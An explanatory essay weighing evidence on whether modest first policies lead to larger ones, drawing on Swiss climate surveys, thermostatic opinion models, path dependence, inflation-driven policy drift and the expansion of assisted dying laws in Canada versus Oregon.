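The best evidence on the other side comes from Switzerland. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,511 voters around the climate referendum of June 13, 2021. In a conjoint experiment, each voter saw four pairs of policy packages whose features varied at random. The packages differed in their target for cutting emissions, their taxes on road fuel, heating oil, meat and flights, and how the government would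 use the revenue. Voters rated each package from 1 (full opposition) to 5 (full support).

The researchers also asked voters whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behavior, such as subsidies for renewable energy, had influenced them personally. Voters who scored two standard deviations higher on this question supported the packages by 0.239 points more on average. The pattern was clearest for road fuel. Between packages without a fuel tax and those with the highest, 0.56 francs a liter, average support fell from 3.04 to 2.66 among voters who reported no influence, but only from 3.16 to 3.09 among those who reported some.

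The conjoint method randomized the packages but not whether voters felt influenced by the earlier policies, so this finding is not strong evidence for sequencing. Montfort and colleagues say that readers should treat the main results as correlations. Concern about the climate, for example, could lead people both to take up a subsidy and to accept a tax.

The researchers reply that in that case the link should be strongest on the left, whereas they found it strongest on the right. Right-wing voters who said the earlier policies had influenced them rated the packages about 3.6 or 3.7, compared with 2 to 2.3 for other right-wing voters. But right-wing voters who say that climate policy changed their behavior may be unusually concerned about the climate to begin with, which a left–right scale would not reveal.

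The density of electric car charging stations doesn't depend on how voters describe themselves. In municipalities with no stations, average support fell from 3.16 without a fuel tax to 2.86 with the highest one. Where there were 2.56 stations per square kilometer, it fell only from 2.94 to 2.89. The researchers count this as evidence for sequencing in the transport sector. At the highest tax, though, support in the two kinds of municipality differed by only 0.03 points. The declines differ mostly because places with many chargers showed less support for packages without a fuel tax. Charger density also had no significant link with support for the packages overall.

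Switzerland had subsidized renewable energy since 2009, but 51.6 percent of voters still rejected a 2021 law that would have raised carbon prices. The government returned to subsidies, and in June 2023, 59.1 percent of voters approved a climate law built around them. The earlier subsidies may have narrowed the 2021 defeat, but they didn't prevent it.

The Swiss and American results are compatible because they concern different effects of a first policy. Swiss voters who thought the earlier policies had worked were more willing to accept a tax, but they had been asked about their own behavior, and someone who has already bought an electric car will pay less under a fuel tax. Americans became more willing when they learned that the first policy would do little, an explanation that concerned the size of the problem that would remain. A first step should therefore build the most support for a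 second if it makes the second cheaper for voters and visibly leaves most of the problem unsolved, and the least if it lets people believe the problem is solved.

### Why the public often wants less after getting more

Neither study followed public opinion over the years after a law had passed. Political scientists who do so often find a thermostatic response: the public tends to want less of a policy after an increase and more after a cut. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write the model as a formula:

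demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose the typical voter wants the government to spend $100 per person on a program, and it now spends $80. Demand for more spending is $20. If Step A raises spending to $95, that demand falls to $5, even though the voter still wants $100.

Suppose that step B would raise spending to $115. Before A, this voter would have chosen B over the status quo, because $115 is $15 from the level she wants and $80 is $20 from it. After A, the status quo is $95, only $5 from that level, so she votes against B. The smaller step has removed the majority for the larger one. For B to win after A, living under A would have to raise her preferred level above $105, the midpoint between $95 and $115.

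Polls that ask whether the government should do more can also miss a real slippery slope. At first the voter would reject a bigger step B, to $125, because it is further from her preferred $100 than the initial $80 is. If A then raises her preferred level to $112, she will vote for B, even though her demand for more has fallen from $20 to $17. Falling demand after a reform is good evidence that the public isn't impatient for the next one, but it doesn't show that people's preferred level has stayed the same. Researchers seldom observe that level directly, because most surveys ask only whether people want more or less.

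The thermostatic pattern has good support. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), the model's main developers, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, give two American examples. After Ronald Reagan sharply raised military spending in the 1980s, fewer people wanted it to go up. After George W. Bush cut taxes in the early 2000s, the belief that taxes were too high declined most among the richer citizens who gained most. Soroka and Wlezien found that news coverage informed the public about changes in defense, welfare and health spending, and that opinion responded. They did not find this for education or the environment, so the model is a weaker guide to climate policy than to the military budget.

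People may also respond to total social spending, not only to the policy in question. Van Hauwaert and colleagues studied American opinion on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1973 to 2019. Opinion in the four areas moved together, partly because the public's preferred levels of spending did and partly because people responded to total social spending. The president's party also affected opinion. A modest rise in the health budget may therefore reduce support for spending on schools.

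Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that most people need to know only which party holds the White House to react to policy. People infer that a Democrat is expanding government and a Republican is shrinking it, and their opinions move in the opposite direction. On issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion goes back and forth and after fifty years is roughly where it began. If each expansion of government made voters want another, their opinions should have moved steadily in one direction.

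Opinion on racial equality, women's equality and the rights of gay Americans has moved in one direction for decades, whichever party was in power. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this to people changing their minds and to younger generations replacing older ones. Changing values could be a common cause of early legal reforms and later, larger ones, so claims that the early reforms led to the later ones look convincing in hindsight but are hard to test. Atkinson and colleagues add that changes in policy reinforce the trend. If so, earlier reforms caused part of the shift in opinion, but we can't tell how much from the trend alone.

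### A model in which voters learn from reform

A first policy can lead people to want a larger one if they had underestimated how much it would benefit them. *The Politics of the Slippery Slope* (Parameswaran, Sekeres and Goldblatt, 2025) models this process mathematically. In the model, voters differ in income and in how much they know. Poorer voters want more public spending and richer ones want less, but many in both groups undervalue public programs. After living under a moderate reform, these voters learn that it is worth more than they thought, and some then support a larger one.

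In a hypothetical example, middle-income voters hold the deciding votes and believe that public programs deliver half as much as they really do.

| | Yearly cost to her | Benefit she expects | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate reform | $100 | $120 | $240 |
| Large reform | $250 | $240 | $480 |

At first she supports the moderate reform, which she expects to leave her $20 better off, and opposes the large one, which she expects to cost her $10. After living under the moderate reform, she learns that it actually leaves her $140 better off and that the large one would leave her $230 better off. She therefore votes for the large reform, which she would not have done without the first step.

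This is a version of Volokh's attitude route, except that voters learn from living under the law and not from its existence alone. The slope depends on voters starting out too pessimistic about the program. They would have nothing to learn if they had judged it correctly, and if they had expected too much, the moderate reform would disappoint them and make the larger one less likely. The slope also fails if voters don't notice the benefits or credit them to something else. The argument is awkward for an opponent to use, because in the model voters move on to B after finding out that A is better than they believed.

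Voters who think ahead may choose a policy for its effect on later votes. *The Slippery Slope*, a University at Buffalo paper, explains that rich voters who know a program's true value may back a watered-down version to avoid strengthening support for a larger reform later. Voters who wrongly think the program is worthless may vote for an exaggerated version, expecting it to fail and show everyone else that they were right. When many voters think ahead like this, there may be no policy that a stable majority prefers to every alternative. Someone who votes against a harmless first step may therefore be reasonably anticipating how other voters will respond to it.

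The model shows that such a slope is possible, but finding out how common it is takes evidence. The paper gives the example of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, saying that people who gained coverage often came to value it more. Yet Soroka says that opinion on health spending after the law showed the thermostatic pattern. Both can be true if the newly insured wanted to go further while a larger number of people, who gained little themselves, felt that the government had done enough. In that case, whether the first step helps the second depends on how many voters it reaches directly and whether those voters decide the next vote.

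## Whether laws extend, lock in or erode after a first step

Most laws change after they pass, usually a little at a time. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic explanation in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the official would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets. Nobody can do that much work, so real officials pick a goal or two and compare a few options close to what the government already does. This approach is called incrementalism.

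Weible shows in *Policy Dynamics* that most changes in US budget outlays from 1800 to 2004 were close to zero. But Lindblom argued that a quick series of small changes could transform a policy faster than an occasional big one.

If governments nearly always move in small steps, a modest law will usually come before a larger one whether or not it helped cause it. If a legislature tossed a coin for each budget every year to decide whether to raise or cut it by 1 percent, some budgets would have grown noticeably after 20 years through small increases, even though no increase made the next more likely.

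### Path dependence and an urn of colored balls

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, calls a process path dependent if each step along a path makes further steps along it more likely, because switching to something else keeps getting harder. He illustrates this with an urn of colored balls.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same color. The first draw has a 1/2 chance of being red. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. After two reds, the chance of a third is 3/4.

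The early draws matter most. The first one moves the share of red balls from 50 percent to either 67 or 33, but once the urn holds 102 balls, no single draw can move the share by a full percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. After ten draws, every number of red draws from zero to ten is equally likely, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin give five heads about a quarter of the time and ten heads about once in a thousand.

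A common cause can produce the same pattern. If no country's first step affects its second, but each country has a fixed chance of taking any step, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, then two thirds of the countries that take the first step will take the second, because they tend to be the ones with higher chances. The match with the urn is exact for sequences of any length. A researcher who knows only which countries took which steps therefore can't tell the two explanations apart, however many countries she studies. She needs a case in which something unrelated to a country's leanings, such as a handful of votes in a close referendum, decided the first step.

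Pierson takes four sources of path dependence from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. High set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have built. People also get better at using it. Coordination makes an arrangement more valuable as more people adopt it; more cars, for example, lead to more fueling stations. Finally, people back the option they expect others to choose, which helps it win. Pierson thinks these forces are especially strong in politics, where institutions resist change and politicians rarely look far ahead. But they don't guarantee that early steps matter. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, shows that returns can increase without path dependence. For example, an option whose advantages grow much faster than its rival's may win whatever happened first.

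Even where path dependence exists, it supports only some slippery-slope claims, because it can make a step hard to reverse without leading to a larger one. The QWERTY keyboard became harder to replace as more people learned it, but it did not turn into anything more extreme. Similarly, having spent money and training on a gun register gives a government reason to keep it, but not to confiscate guns. The register makes confiscation easier only by listing the owners' addresses.

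A first step can also block the next one. Once American employers had set up health insurance plans, insurers and many workers had something to lose from a single public plan. Pierson expects "bounded change" rather than a permanent freeze. Someone who opposes a first step can reasonably cite path dependence as a sign that it will be hard to undo, but needs separate evidence that it will lead to a larger one.

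### Laws that weaken without a vote

Policy drift occurs when a law's effects change because circumstances have changed but its text has not. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in a 2004 article on American social policy. The federal minimum wage is a simple example, because Congress set it as a fixed dollar amount and it has bought less as prices have risen.

The rate has been $7.25 an hour since July 24, 2009, as Chartier (2026) reports in *$7.25 To $25?*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009) was 215.351 that month. For October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gives 337.511. The wage in July 2009 dollars is therefore:

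$7.25 × 215.351 ÷ 337.511 = $4.63

The federal minimum wage has lost 36 percent of its purchasing power in about 17 years, without a vote in Congress to weaken it. Congress would have to raise the rate to $11.36 to restore its 2009 value. So far, the 2009 increase to $7.25 has not led Congress to pass a larger one.

According to Stanton (2026), in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*, twenty states still use the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The other states have set higher rates, and only about 1 percent of workers earn exactly $7.25.

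Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, would expect this kind of response. They studied labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance in the United States since the mid-twentieth century. In all four areas, drift mobilized people but limited what they could do. Groups built around the old law had to find new members, money or allies. New groups formed among the people the law served badly, and often clashed with the older groups over strategy. Because the old law was still in force and hard to amend, both tended to work around it through state governments, courts or agencies.

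Drift eventually ended in major reform in health care and welfare, but not in labor law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose all four cases because drift had occurred, so their study can't show how often laws drift rather than grow.

Erosion may also encourage bolder demands. In June 2026 Senator Chris Murphy proposed raising the federal minimum wage in stages to $25, more than twice the level that would make up for inflation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Stanton notes that an increase would still need some Republican votes to pass the Senate.

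Drift can loosen a restriction as well as shrink a benefit. In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax on machine guns, short-barreled shotguns and some other weapons. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) puts the tax's original value at more than $4,000 in today's money, enough to keep most people from buying one of these weapons. Congress left the amount unchanged for decades, and inflation removed 95 percent of its value, even as other gun controls multiplied.

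A law can also become much stricter or cover many more people without any second decision. Inflation cut the value of a $1,000 limit on individual campaign contributions by more than two thirds between 1976 and 2002, which made the limit much stricter. The number of people barred from voting by laws on felony convictions rose from 1.17 million in 1976 to 6.1 million in 2016, mainly because the courts convicted many more people. Someone worried about where a law will lead should therefore check whether its dollar amounts rise with prices and how many more people it could come to cover.

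### Assisted dying in Canada and Oregon

Opponents of assisted dying often predict that a law limited to people close to death will later extend to others. Canada's 2016 law and Oregon's, in force since 1997, both began with such a limit. Canada required that a patient's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable", and Oregon requires an illness expected to kill within six months.

| Place and year | Change | Type of change |
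|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2021 | Admitted people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable | Who qualifies |
| Canada, 2021 | Scheduled the admission of people whose only condition is a mental illness for 2023; later postponed it to March 2027 | Who qualifies |
| Canada, 2021 | Dropped a ten-day wait for people near death and required one witness instead of two | Procedure |
| Quebec, 2024 | Allowed people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's to make a request before they lose the capacity to consent | Both |
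| Oregon, 2020 | Waived the 15-day wait for patients likely to die sooner | Procedure |
| Oregon, 2022–2023 | Stopped requiring patients to live in the state | Who qualifies, but by address and not by illness |

The prediction came true in Canada within five years. More than 25 years after Oregon's law took effect, legislators had made it quicker to use and opened it to non-residents, but had not changed the six-month rule.

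The number of assisted deaths is a poor guide to whether a law has been extended to more kinds of people. In Oregon, it rose from 16 in 1998 to more than 350 in 2024, although the medical test stayed the same. Health Canada counted about 16,500 assisted deaths in its report for 2024, around 5 percent of all deaths in the country. Only about 4 percent of the people who had assisted deaths were not near death already, so most would have met the 2016 rule that death be foreseeable.

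Like Oregon, the eight other states and Washington, D.C., that passed similar laws between 2008 and 2021 still had the six-month rule at the end of 2024. A California senator proposed dropping it that year, in language close to Canada's, but withdrew the bill. Together the ten laws had been in force for about 99 years without such an extension. If each law had the same chance of being extended in any year, that chance is unlikely to be above about 3 percent. Each law could still have up to about a one in four chance of being extended over a decade. The ten places also copy one another's laws and share a federal constitution, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated countries would.

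Canada probably differs mainly because of its constitution. In 1997 the US Supreme Court found no constitutional right to assisted suicide. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), Canada's Supreme Court held that the ban on it violated the rights of competent adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition that caused them intolerable suffering. The court did not require them to be dying. In May 2016, before Parliament had passed any law, Alberta's Court of Appeal approved an assisted death for a woman who was not terminally ill and whose condition was psychiatric.

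The law that Parliament passed the next month was therefore narrower than what the courts already allowed. In 2019 a Quebec judge struck down the law's requirement that death be foreseeable, in a case brought by two people with severe disabilities. The federal government did not appeal, and Parliament then rewrote the law. Without the 2016 law, the ban would have lapsed for everyone covered by the *Carter* ruling, including people who were not near death, so the first law probably delayed the extension rather than causing it.

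The slippery-slope claim has more support if the *Carter* ruling is counted as the first step. Lawyers for the federal government had warned the court about Belgium, where doctors had performed euthanasia on people with psychiatric disorders and the law had recently been extended to minors. The judges replied that such cases would fall outside the limits they were suggesting. Six years later, Parliament voted to make people whose only condition was a mental illness eligible, with the change to take effect two years after that. No court had ordered the change, but the Senate had pressed for it, arguing in part that excluding these people was discriminatory.

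That argument is much easier to make once other patients who aren't dying qualify, so this is the best candidate in Canada for a step that an earlier step helped to cause. Yet legislators who had voted for the principle hesitated as the date came near, and Parliament postponed it twice, first to 2024 and then to March 17, 2027.

Changing public values could also be part of the explanation. Quebec's legislature passed its own assisted dying law in 2014, before the *Carter* ruling, and later went further than Parliament by allowing advance requests. Since Quebec moved first both times, its public probably favored assisted dying more than the rest of Canada did to begin with.

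Commentators disagree about whether Canada's record shows a slippery slope. The ethicist Daryl Pullman, who compared Canada with California in 2023, thinks it does. The two have similar populations, but in 2021 about 10,000 Canadians and fewer than 500 Californians died with assistance. Canada's later amendments don't explain the whole gap, because Canadian doctors could give the drugs themselves from the start, while Californians have to take them unaided. The legal scholar Jocelyn Downie and the philosopher Udo Schüklenk argued in 2021 that Canada's experience does not support the slippery slope argument, because the courts' reading of constitutional rights explains the wider criteria. Their case is strong for people with physical illnesses who are not near death, but weaker for people with only a mental illness.

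### How often laws change anyway

Legislatures often change their laws, which makes Canada's amendment after five years less striking. Colorado, for example, adopted 55 policies on oil and gas development between 2007 and 2019, or about four a year, according to Weible. Some added rules, and others changed or removed them. Canada's 2016 law also required Parliament to review it and commissioned studies of mental illness, advance requests and minors, so some later debate about extending it was certain.

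Someone who counts any later change as the next step will nearly always find one. A fairer test is to specify the next step in advance and also count changes in the opposite direction. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did something similar for American federal programs, tracking the survival and budgets of domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were not permanent, and both their survival and their size depended strongly on how far the party balance in Congress had shifted since they began. A prediction based only on the first step therefore leaves out the effect of later elections.
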